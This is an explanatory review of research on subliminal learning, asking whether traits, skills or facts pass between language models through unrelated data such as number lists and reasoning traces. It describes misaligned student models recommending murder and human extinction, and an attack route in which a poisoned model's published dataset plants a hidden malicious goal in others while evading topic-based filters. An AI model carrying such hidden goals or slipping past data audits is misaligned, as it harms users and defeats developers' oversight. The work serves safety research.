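# Does hidden transfer between language models carry facts and skills, or only dispositions?

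## What the question asks: dispositions, skills and facts

In hidden transfer, which the research literature calls subliminal learning, one language model passes a property to another through text that has no meaningful connection to that property. The first model, the teacher, writes the text. Researchers filter it and train the second model, the student, on what remains (the transfer data). The student then shows the property, although nobody can find it in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described this for dispositions, such as a liking for owls or a general tendency to give malicious answers. It is much less clear whether facts and skills can pass the same way. This matters because developers try to keep some facts and skills, such as those useful for making biological weapons, out of their models altogether.

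### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a few digits. At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

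The software draws the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A text model outputs only these probabilities, so its French, its stated opinions about animals and its answers to chemistry questions are all expressed through them. The same set of numbers inside the model produces the probabilities in every case.

Those numbers are the weights, which set the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. A modern model has billions of them. At each step of training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the training text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide training into stages. Pre-training runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and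 produces a base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller and more specific dataset.

Research on hidden transfer uses "base model" more loosely, for whatever trained weights the teacher or student starts from. Often this is a model that its developer has already fine-tuned into a chatbot. For example, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) made every teacher and student in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a chat model that also accepts images. Researchers usually make a teacher from a base model either by fine-tuning it or by leaving its weights unchanged and putting an instruction, called the system prompt, before every input.

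Many of the experiments fine-tune with a cheap method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained only a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a matrix with 12,288 rows and as many columns, which is the size Hu and colleagues discuss for GPT-3, full fine-tuning changes about 151 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 2 trains 49,152. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt the model to a task. This would be a technical footnote if hidden transfer did not seem so sensitive to it. One investigation puts the suspicion in its title, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), and Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and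 colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, got stronger transfer in several experiments by restricting LoRA to the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another.

### Distillation, on text and on probabilities

Distillation is an ordinary industrial technique in which a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Usually the teacher is larger or more capable, and the developer wants the student to pick up its abilities. This can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Distillation has two forms, and results on hidden transfer can depend on which one an experiment uses.

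In sampled-token distillation the student trains on the text that the teacher wrote. In logit distillation it trains to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities at each position. The technique goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which called these probabilities soft targets. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities $q$ and the student's probabilities $p$, added up over all positions:

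$$\sum_t \sum_i q_{t,i} \log \frac{q_{t,i}}{p_{t,i}}$$

Suppose a teacher is continuing a list of numbers and gives 47 a probability of 0.40, 12 a probability of 0.35 and 87 a probability of 0.02. If the teacher writes 47, a student that trains on the text sees only that 47 came next. The student would need a great many samples from similar lists to learn that 12 was nearly as likely, and even more to detect whether 87 was slightly likelier than it should be. Logit distillation gives the student all of these probabilities at once, and *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes it as the richer signal. Training on text is still a form of the same method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when only the text is available, the teacher's probabilities become one for the sampled token and zero for everything else, and the formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning.

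Outsiders can usually get only text from a company's model, while a developer that holds both the teacher and the student can easily get probabilities. So a property that passes only through logit distillation is mainly a concern inside a single laboratory, or for people who work with downloadable models, while one that passes through sampled tokens could spread through any published dataset. Dubiński and colleagues report a case in which a numerical skill partly passed to the student through probabilities, but through sampled tokens the student learned only the format of the answers.

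### The owl example

Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that did not fit a strict numerical format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it named the owl far more often than before the fine-tuning, although its training data contained no mention of owls.

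The experiment worked when teacher and student started from the same base model (a "shared base") and failed when, for instance, the teacher came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and the student from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. That failure is the best reply to Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who suggested in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that the researchers might have failed to remove every meaningful reference to the trait. Any competent model should be able to understand such a reference, yet a student with a different base did not reliably pick up the preference. Language models used as classifiers could not reliably detect the trait in the data either, nor could the researchers when they read through many examples.

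### Dispositions, skills and facts

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal. A skill is the ability to work out correct answers to a class of tasks, such as counting how often the letter "e" occurs in a list of a dozen words. A fact is a specific piece of information that a model can state or use, for example that table salt melts at about 801 °C.

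One rough way to tell dispositions, skills and facts apart is to ask what a one-line instruction could do. For a disposition, it can be enough: "You love owls" makes a model talk as if it did. For a skill, it does very little: "You are excellent at counting letters" barely helps a model that miscounts. For a fact, such as a melting point the model has never encountered, no instruction will work unless it includes the number. The first experiments on hidden transfer mostly concerned dispositions, but Dubiński and colleagues chose their tasks partly because system prompts do not easily produce the behaviour those tasks require.

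Even for the owl kind, "disposition" may overstate what transfers. A student of an owl-loving teacher may name owls because it has acquired the liking, or only because it has become more likely to mention owls. The usual experiment cannot distinguish these, since the teacher always likes the thing in question. Amjith and colleagues therefore added teachers instructed to hate it. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, against 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. For cats, then, it was mostly the topic that transferred. For the colour crimson, however, students of a crimson-hating teacher gave it as their favourite colour 3% of the time, against 65% for students of a crimson-loving teacher. Some attitude therefore seems to transfer in some cases, but this should not be assumed in all of them.

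The distinction between dispositions and facts is no clearer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. This rule looks like a disposition because it describes what the model tends to do, but it is also an arbitrary piece of information. Nobody could derive it from general knowledge, it fits in one sentence, and a student either has it or does not. Security researchers would call such a rule a backdoor, and it is partly a fact expressed through behaviour.

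Skills have the same problem. Counting letters draws on facts about spelling, which a model that handles text as tokens does not see directly. In their hardest test, Dubiński and colleagues asked whether a student could learn to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turns four input numbers into four output numbers. This could equally be called a skill or knowledge of the 420 numbers that define the network. The labels help sort experiments, but what an experiment shows depends more on how much information the student would need and where it could have got it.

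### Why this matters for hazard filtering

Hazard filtering means removing dangerous technical material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for biology. The first stage checks each document against a list of suspicious terms such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pre-training documents, go straight into the training set. In the full version, a classifier scores the rest, and the filter removes any document that scores above a threshold. The classifier is a small model fine-tuned on documents labelled by experts. The resulting models knew much less about the targeted biology and were hard to retrain on it.

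Both stages depend on what a document is about. A list of numbers has no topic and contains no term from the blocklist, so it would pass the first stage and the classifier would never see it, whichever model wrote it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues more generally that standard data audits would miss the signal, but it also finds a trace in the gradients (the weight adjustments that the data would cause), which a different kind of audit might use. Careful filtering of web text does not solve the problem either, because developers increasingly add model-written data later, during fine-tuning.

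Whether hidden transfer threatens hazard filtering depends on what it carries. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering does much about propensities, their word for roughly what this report calls dispositions. They point to other groups' models, which were trained on data filtered for toxic text and were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents. Hidden transfer is therefore a way around the filter if it carries facts. If it carries only dispositions, it passes on traits that filtering was already poor at stopping.

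### Three possible answers and a test

There are three answers for the evidence to decide between:

- The channel carries only dispositions. A student may become fonder of owls or more willing to give harmful advice, but it gets no better at any task and learns no facts.
- The channel also revives latent knowledge, meaning information that sits in a model's weights but that the model does not normally express. The student does get better at something, because its weights already held most of what it needed.
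- The channel also carries information that the student never had.

An improvement in the student's accuracy rules out the first answer, provided that a control student, trained in the same way on the base model's own outputs, does not also improve. Revival and new information are harder to tell apart because they can produce identical scores, so distinguishing them requires the history of the weights. Teacher and student have a nearest common ancestor, the most recent set of weights from which both descend. If that ancestor already contained the information, transfer may only have revived it. If the teacher acquired the information after the two lines split, and the student had no other source, it must have come through the transfer data.

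In most experiments the ancestor is easy to identify because the researchers made both models from the same base model. With commercial models, it may be older than the product names suggest. Cloud and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and thought this was probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the weights. Outsiders cannot inspect what that checkpoint contained.

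It is hard to prove that an ancestor model lacked a piece of knowledge, because a wrong answer shows only that the model did not produce the information. The model may still have latent knowledge, which by definition ordinary questions fail to bring out. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing the information. A network with random weights cannot have appeared in anyone's pre-training data, and neither can an implanted fact, which researchers make up and train into the teacher so that they can trace where it goes.

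The owl preference does not help to decide between revival and new information, because any base model knows what an owl is. Letter counting is a case of revival, since the base model that Dubiński and colleagues used already got 27.3% of their counting questions right. The random network is a case of new information, since only 3 of its 3,000 answers even had the right format before training. The French rule involves both. The base model could already write French and could presumably tell which names were female, so it lacked only the connection between the two. That connection is a very small amount of new information by the common-ancestor test. The test shows where information came from, but not how much of it the channel can hold. A one-sentence rule contains far less information than a forty-step laboratory protocol, so its transfer does not show that such a protocol could also be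 transferred.

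## Before 2025: students taught on unrelated inputs, and arithmetic on model weights

Two older lines of research bear on whether hidden transfer could carry facts. In one, researchers trained students on inputs that had little to do with the ability they wanted to copy. In the other, they studied the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, treating them as quantities that can be added, subtracted and combined.

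### A digit the student never saw

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a large network on 60,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's probabilities.

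They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its errors occurred because its bias for the class 3 was much too low, since no training image had been a 3. This bias is a constant that the network adds to its score for 3 on every image. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the threes right, and its errors on all digits fell from 206 to 109. They chose 3.5 because it worked best on the test set, so this small correction did not come from the teacher. When the student trained only on 7s and 8s, it got 47.3% of the test images wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction.

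The student could do this because it learned from the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers. The teacher might give one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Over thousands of images, these probabilities contain a good deal of information about what makes a shape look like a 3. They are too small to affect training much, so Hinton and colleagues divided all the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 20, a class a million times less likely than the winner becomes about half as likely, and one a billion times less likely becomes about a third as likely, a difference large enough for the student to learn from easily. Although the student never saw a 3, every image it saw came with the teacher's score for 3.

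### Memorized associations

A student can work out the structure of digits from neighbouring cases, but arbitrary facts have no such structure. Knowing a thousand people's telephone numbers doesn't help anyone guess the next person's. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested whether a teacher's probabilities leak facts of this kind. Their teacher, made from the small language model GPT-2, memorized 6,000 strings of three random numbers, each with a class picked at random from 1,000. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the strings, then classified the rest. Students trained on 20% of the strings got 21.3% of the rest right, compared with 52.4% for those trained on 50% and 65.2% for those trained on 80%. Guessing would have given about 0.1%.

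The simplest case that Behrens and Zdeborová analysed, a model with a single layer of weights and two classes, shows how the student can correctly classify examples it never saw, even though the classes were random. The teacher's logit for an input is a weighted sum of the input's numbers. The student is given both the numbers and the logit, so each example provides one linear equation in which the unknowns are the teacher's weights. If there are 1,600 weights, about 1,600 examples are enough to solve for all of them, whatever weights the student started with. The student then has the same weights as the teacher, so it also gets the unseen examples right.

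Larger networks did not follow this account exactly, and the GPT-2 students never fully recovered their teacher. Still, the experiment is an early demonstration that distillation can pass on arbitrary associations missing from the student's data. The facts leaked through the teacher's probabilities for the classes on which the student was later tested. The leak disappears as the temperature falls towards zero, because the probabilities then show only the teacher's top answer. In a small network with one hidden layer, test accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers deleted a class's entries from the teacher's probabilities.

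### Copying a model with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) used much stranger inputs in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, a study of how models can be stolen. The attacker can query a company's model but has no access to its weights or training data. The victim models were fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model that Google had released for tasks such as classifying text and finding answers in it. The attacker sent the victim strings of random words from a Wikipedia vocabulary, recorded its answers, and fine-tuned a public copy of BERT on the strings and answers. For question answering, the attacker made up a "passage" of random words and a "question" from some of the same words, with an opening such as "what" and a question mark at the end.

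| Task | Victim | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD, F1 score) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |

With ten times as many random queries, the question-answering copy reached 85.8. The attacker also didn't need the victim's probabilities. For copies made with Wikipedia text, using only the top answer lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 91.3% on sentiment and from 77.8% to 77.1% on sentence pairs. With the memorized strings, by contrast, top answers alone leaked nothing. The BERT copies were learning general skills for which pretraining had prepared them well, and labels alone were enough to guide their training.

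Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering victim models that differed only in their random seeds. On nonsensical random queries, the victims' answers agreed with an average F1 of only 41.2, compared with 96.9 on their training questions. But copies trained on the queries where the victims agreed were much better. The useful signal was therefore largely what any well-trained model would have produced. People could rarely see it, and human annotators gave exactly the victims' answer to only 22% of a sample of the random queries on which all the victims agreed.

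This explains why the base model mattered so little. XLNet, a different and stronger pretrained model, scored higher after training on a BERT victim's answers to random queries (80.9) than BERT did (79.1). A network without language pretraining scored 55.9 at best. Krishna and colleagues concluded that an attacker should start from the strongest model available, and that matching the victim's architecture was "a secondary concern". Their results do contain a faint sign that matching helps, since on sentence pairs a copy that started from the smaller version of BERT did better with a victim of the same size (75.7%) than with a larger one (72.5%). But copying still worked with a greater mismatch in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, where Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained a multilingual model on a single-language English victim's labels for gibberish. The copy handled several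 other languages far better than the victim did.

In the owl experiment, the student learned without seeing any answers about animals, but it needed the same base model as its teacher. A reader of the earlier work in 2020 would have expected a capable student to learn from almost any input as long as the teacher's outputs were answers to the task in question, and would have expected any good base model to work. Cloud and colleagues repeated the effect with a digit classifier whose student never received the teacher's scores for any digit.

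### Task vectors

The second line of research concerns what fine-tuning does to the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the complete list of a model's weights, so $\tau$ is a list of the same length that records how far each weight moved. Anyone who has it can make a new model with weights

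$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 1$ this gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. The interesting cases are the ones in which it gives something that nobody has trained.

One of these is subtraction. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. This lowered the original model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and made it only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the share only to 1.8%. In image classifiers, subtraction lowered the largest model's average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on a general test fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size in each layer had little effect, so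 the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

Addition combines abilities. A model with the task vectors of two image tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. A model with all eight kept 91.2%. Task vectors can even fill in for missing data. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp reviews, Ilharco and colleagues took a task vector for the sentiment of Amazon reviews and added the difference between two others, which came from training on unlabelled Yelp and Amazon text:

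$$\tau_{\text{Yelp, sentiment}} \approx \tau_{\text{Amazon, sentiment}} + (\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}})$$

In the smallest model this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, and training on real Yelp labels gave 91.1%.

Task vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal, pointing in unrelated directions, and Ilharco and colleagues suspected that this was why they could be added with so little interference. Combining task vectors can still affect other abilities, so a model's behaviour does not divide into a direction for toxicity, another for reading house numbers, and so on, as neatly as many people concluded from the paper. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026), a search for the best strengths at which to combine several task vectors left the small language model Qwen3-1.7B with a score of 21.7 on a programming test that none of the vectors was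 meant to affect. Further training from the same merged model brought the score to 50.0.

### What happens to facts

Toxicity is a disposition and reading house numbers is a skill. Researchers have since trained models on sets of facts and examined the resulting weight changes.

How well a model learns new facts depends on which of its layers are trained. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports experiments on a mixture of questions, some with answers the model already knew and some with answers that were new to it. With training restricted to the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, the model got 94.1% of the new facts right, almost as many as with full training (94.6%). With training restricted to the attention layers, it got only 1.0% right but still answered 94.6% of the familiar questions, so it had learned how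 to do the task but almost none of the new facts. Dubiński and colleagues got stronger hidden transfer in several experiments when they restricted LoRA to the attention layers. If this result about facts holds for other models, the set-up that helps a student pick up its teacher's dispositions is poorly suited to storing facts.

Storing facts also takes capacity. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs on a telephone book of invented people and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". At any given rank, recall got worse as they added items, and lower ranks failed with fewer items. They also divided a telephone book of 64,000 tokens equally among eight LoRAs of rank 4. These could store the book when the software always picked the right LoRA, but a single LoRA of rank 32, with the same total number of trainable weights, could not.

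If it is unclear which LoRA to use, one option is to merge several. But two fine-tunings may push the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose three of them changed one weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4. A plain average gives +0.13, which is not close to any of the three changes. A method called TIES first sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero. For every weight it then picks the sign with the larger total, here plus (0.8 against 0.4), and averages only the changes with that sign, which gives +0.4. Another method, DARE, deletes a random fraction $p$ of the changes and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to make up for the loss. Deleting even 90% at random is reasonable if most of the changes are redundant.

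Facts seem to degrade as more sets of weights are merged. Back and colleagues stored 15 recent machine-learning papers in 15 LoRAs and asked detailed questions about them. When they merged the three LoRAs that looked most relevant to a question, merging with TIES worked about as well as a single LoRA trained on all the papers. DARE did worse, and they suggest that its random deletion removes essential pieces of memorized information. When they merged between one and five LoRAs, always including every paper the questions required, answers got steadily worse with each added LoRA. Merging still works well enough for people to build on. In *MeMo* (2026), each collection of texts has its own task vector, and merging a new collection into an existing memory takes about 48 hours of GPU time, compared with 72 for retraining on everything.

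Comparing this decline with the eight image tasks that kept 91.2% of their accuracy gives only weak evidence that facts are more fragile than skills, because the models, measures and merging methods all differ. Much of the loss from merging also has a simpler explanation.

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, of which 1,000 were common to all three, and averaged the weights. Their measure of memorization is 1.00 for the original GPT-2 and gets lower as a model memorizes more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The averaged model scored about 0.66 on the articles that only one copy had seen, but 0.24 on the common ones. The definition of a task vector shows why one might expect this. If $M$ models start from the same weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, their average is

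$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau_i) = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\tau_i$$

A change that all three models made keeps its full strength. A change that only one of them made shrinks to a third.

Whether something survives averaging depends mainly on how many of the models learned it, not on whether it is a fact. Zaman and colleagues found the same pattern for other kinds of learning. They taught six copies of BERT six different arbitrary rules, such as giving a review a fixed label whenever a certain made-up token appears. The average of the six lost practically all of the rules and got slightly better at judging sentiment, which all six had learned. They also averaged a model biased by the age of a text's author with one biased by the author's gender. One measure of age bias fell from 0.185 to 0.063, with almost no loss of accuracy. Biases are dispositions,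 and they faded as readily as the news articles did. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) likewise found that merging keeps what the models share and quickly degrades what they do not, even when the models are trained one after another, which otherwise makes them merge better.

### Are facts more fragile than styles and skills?

Compression gives a more direct comparison because it acts on a single model. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. Keeping only the largest gives a smaller model. *Beyond Variance* (2026) reports that models compressed this way retain syntax but lose factual recall. Another method, designed to protect knowledge, helped less on a reasoning test, scoring 45.5% against 41.2% for SVD. The paper suggests this may be because models store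 facts and reasoning differently.

*ACE-Compression* (2026) points the other way. It covers models compressed by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, and by pruning, which deletes weights. Broad knowledge held up better than the models' ability to keep up a persona, work out what other people are thinking and follow a procedure through a whole answer. A persona is close to what this report calls a disposition, so here a disposition survived compression less well than knowledge did.

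The two results conflict less than they seem to, because *ACE-Compression* also finds that compression damages detailed and rarely used abilities more than coarse ones. A compressed model that can still name Paris as the capital of France may have lost a melting point that appeared in only a handful of its training documents. An implanted fact, or a step in a hazardous protocol, is probably more like the melting point. But both papers compress whole models, including everything learned in pre-training, so their results may not apply to a task vector, which is far smaller.

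*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes experiments in which OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, learned facts about invented people. The researchers computed the change in each of 112 weight matrices and used SVD to split it into pieces. Removing the largest piece of each change lowered accuracy on the new facts. The researchers interpret this piece as carrying part of what the new facts have in common. For example, every training document put an answer in the same position, which made answers in general more likely there. A weight change that stores facts therefore seems to contain a part that behaves much like a disposition, as well as the details that distinguish one invented person from another. A student that recovered only the largest piece of its teacher's task vector might learn to answer in the right form but still get the answers wrong.

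None of these experiments settles whether facts are more fragile than broad tendencies. A clean test would be to train a body of facts into one copy of a base model and a style into another, reduce both task vectors by the same amounts, and see which disappeared first. The evidence so far suggests that rare, specific facts need a larger and more exact part of the weight change than a broad tendency does.

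### Why the arithmetic needs a shared base

All the models that Ilharco and colleagues combined came from the same pretrained weights. This shared starting point was necessary because the units in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. Two networks trained from different random starting points therefore end up with different arrangements, and usually with differences that no reordering would remove. Unit 5 may help to recognize digits in one model, and unit 212 in the other. A task vector from the first model that strengthens the connections of unit 5 would then change something unrelated in the second.

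*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same condition in terms of loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor tend to stay in one "basin", a region of weights where the loss is low. A straight line between two of them mostly stays in the basin too, so weights partway along it still make a working model. Independently trained models generally sit in different basins, and the weights between them make poor models. When Zaman and colleagues gradually moved a fine-tuned model's weights towards a set of random weights, its accuracy dropped to chance.

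Several groups have tried to remove the restriction by translating the task vector. Rebasin rearranges one model's weights to bring it into the other's basin. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) filters the task vector, using gradient signs to choose which changes to carry over to the new model. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) uses a few examples to find a rotation from one image model's weights to another's. In that study, task vectors made from LoRAs or from selected attention weights transferred better than those made from all the weights. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) extends the idea to models whose layers differ in width, with no further training.

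Such methods make sense only if a task vector's content can carry over to a different base model, and the main obstacle is that the two models use different coordinates. To translate between them, someone has to deliberately align the two models using their weights. A student that shares its teacher's base doesn't need this step. A student trained on number lists from a model with a different base gets no such help, which fits the owl preference's failure to transfer between different bases.

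### The facts are in the weight difference

Suppose a developer creates a teacher by fine-tuning a base model to state an invented melting point that it could not state before. The teacher's weights are the base weights plus the task vector, so the task vector must contain whatever the base model lacked, in a form that works with the base weights. The same is true of a skill or a disposition, no matter how easily merging or compression would damage the information.

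It does not hold for a teacher whose preference for owls comes only from a system prompt, because the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and the task vector is therefore zero.

A student with the same base model as its fine-tuned teacher starts exactly one task vector away from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain conditions, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs does not move the student further from the teacher. But the teacher's outputs on number lists may depend strongly on some parts of the task vector and hardly at all on the part that stores a fact such as a melting point. It is not yet known how much of the task vector a student can recover from outputs unrelated to the task.

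## July 2025: preferences and misalignment pass through numbers and code

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and six co-authors published the owl experiment on 22 July 2025. Cloud and Le had done the work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Nature published a revised version in April 2026. Besides the experiments on language models, the paper contains a theorem about why transfer should happen and a small experiment with digit recognition, which is the part most directly relevant to skills.

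### From an owl prompt to an owl student

The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano as the base model, a small OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune through its online service. To make a teacher, Cloud and colleagues gave it a system prompt that began "You love owls. You think about owls all the time" and told it to put this love into its answers. They then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which reuses the procedure, gives a typical request: continue 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random three-digit numbers, separated by commas.

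The filter kept a reply only if it consisted of one to ten whole numbers from 0 to 999 in an approved format. The researchers collected 30,000 replies from each teacher, and the filter removed between 23% and 38% of them. They drew 10,000 at random from the rest, so that every student trained on the same amount of data. The student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, was trained on the requests and replies without the system prompt.

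Afterwards they asked the student about its favourite animal in many ways and compared its answers with those of GPT-4.1 nano before any fine-tuning, and with those of a control student trained on number lists that GPT-4.1 nano produced without a system prompt. The control student is the more important comparison, because fine-tuning on numbers alone could change a model's answers about animals, whatever the source of the numbers. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for the control. In the main results, the students' preferences moved towards the teacher's for all five animals and all five trees.

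These percentages depend a good deal on the questions. A reader of Cloud and colleagues' announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, repeated the owl experiment and asked for a favourite animal in one lowercase word. The original GPT-4.1 nano already gave "owl" a probability of 66%, and training on the numbers raised it to 93%. When the reader asked for the model's *least* favourite animal, training also raised "owl", from outside the top twenty tokens to about 1%. This suggested that the training might only make the model more likely to say "owl", not make it prefer owls, a doubt that Amjith and colleagues later tested with teachers that hated things.

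Cloud and colleagues also repeated the experiment with teachers they had fine-tuned on the evaluation questions, and the preferences transferred again. This is relevant to whether facts transfer, because a teacher that has learned a new fact in training also has different weights from its base model.

Results with downloadable models were less consistent. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Cloud and colleagues found transfer in Qwen2.5-7B with a rank-8 LoRA only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. They had more success when the test question resembled the training data, for example when it began with a phrase like "Here are 3 numbers:". The strongest results came from models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works.

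### Misaligned teachers, code and reasoning

A second group of teachers was misaligned, meaning here that they gave malicious or dangerous answers. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing code with security holes, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher of this kind and had it write number lists. They removed badly formatted replies and numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

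Students of the misaligned teacher nevertheless gave harmful answers. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model recommended eliminating humanity to end suffering. The student's training on lists of integers included nothing like these answers. But they express a disposition rather than new knowledge of how to kill, since ordinary text such as crime novels already contains the idea of murdering someone in their sleep.

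Preferences also passed through computer code after Cloud and colleagues had removed explicit references to the trait. Misalignment passed through reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers a mathematics problem. Cloud and colleagues kept only traces that reached the correct answer and contained no misaligned reasoning. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while students of several aligned teachers did not. This experiment is closer to industrial practice than the number lists, since developers do train models on correct reasoning from other models. But it is weaker evidence that the signal has no meaning, because a filter could miss hints in a trace's tone or in which details it includes, and a list of integers leaves much less room for such hints.

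The researchers also tried to detect the trait by putting examples from the data in a model's prompt, but the model did not reliably pick up the trait from reading them, without any change to its weights. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that had written the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from. The student is therefore unlikely to be reading a message in the numbers. Its behaviour changes because training on them changes its weights.

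### The Nature version

The article in Nature has a new title, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, and an additional author, Sören Mindermann. Its main results still concern preferences, code and misalignment. Nature Asia reports that the article calls favourite animals and trees simplistic traits and leaves it to further research whether more complex ones can pass in the same way. The mechanism was also still unclear.

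The 2025 announcement advised developers to use safety evaluations that look deeper than a model's behaviour. The Nature version is more specific and suggests monitoring a model's internal workings, while a passage quoted by Live Science also suggests monitoring the origins of models and training data. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Live Science that an attacker could exploit the effect by fine-tuning a downloadable model to have a hidden malicious goal, using it to write a dataset that other people would find useful, and publishing the dataset. If someone then fine-tuned the same base model on that dataset, their model might acquire the goal. Hollinsworth thought accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

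### The gradient theorem

The core of Cloud and colleagues' theorem is that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher. Proving this takes only a few lines of algebra.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the shared base model. The teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + d$, where $d$ is a small change, in effect a very small task vector. Let $F(\theta)$ be the list of all the outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ gives on the transfer data, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of $F$ at $\theta_0$. This is a table with one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. Because $d$ is small,

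$$F(\theta_0 + d) \approx F(\theta_0) + Jd$$

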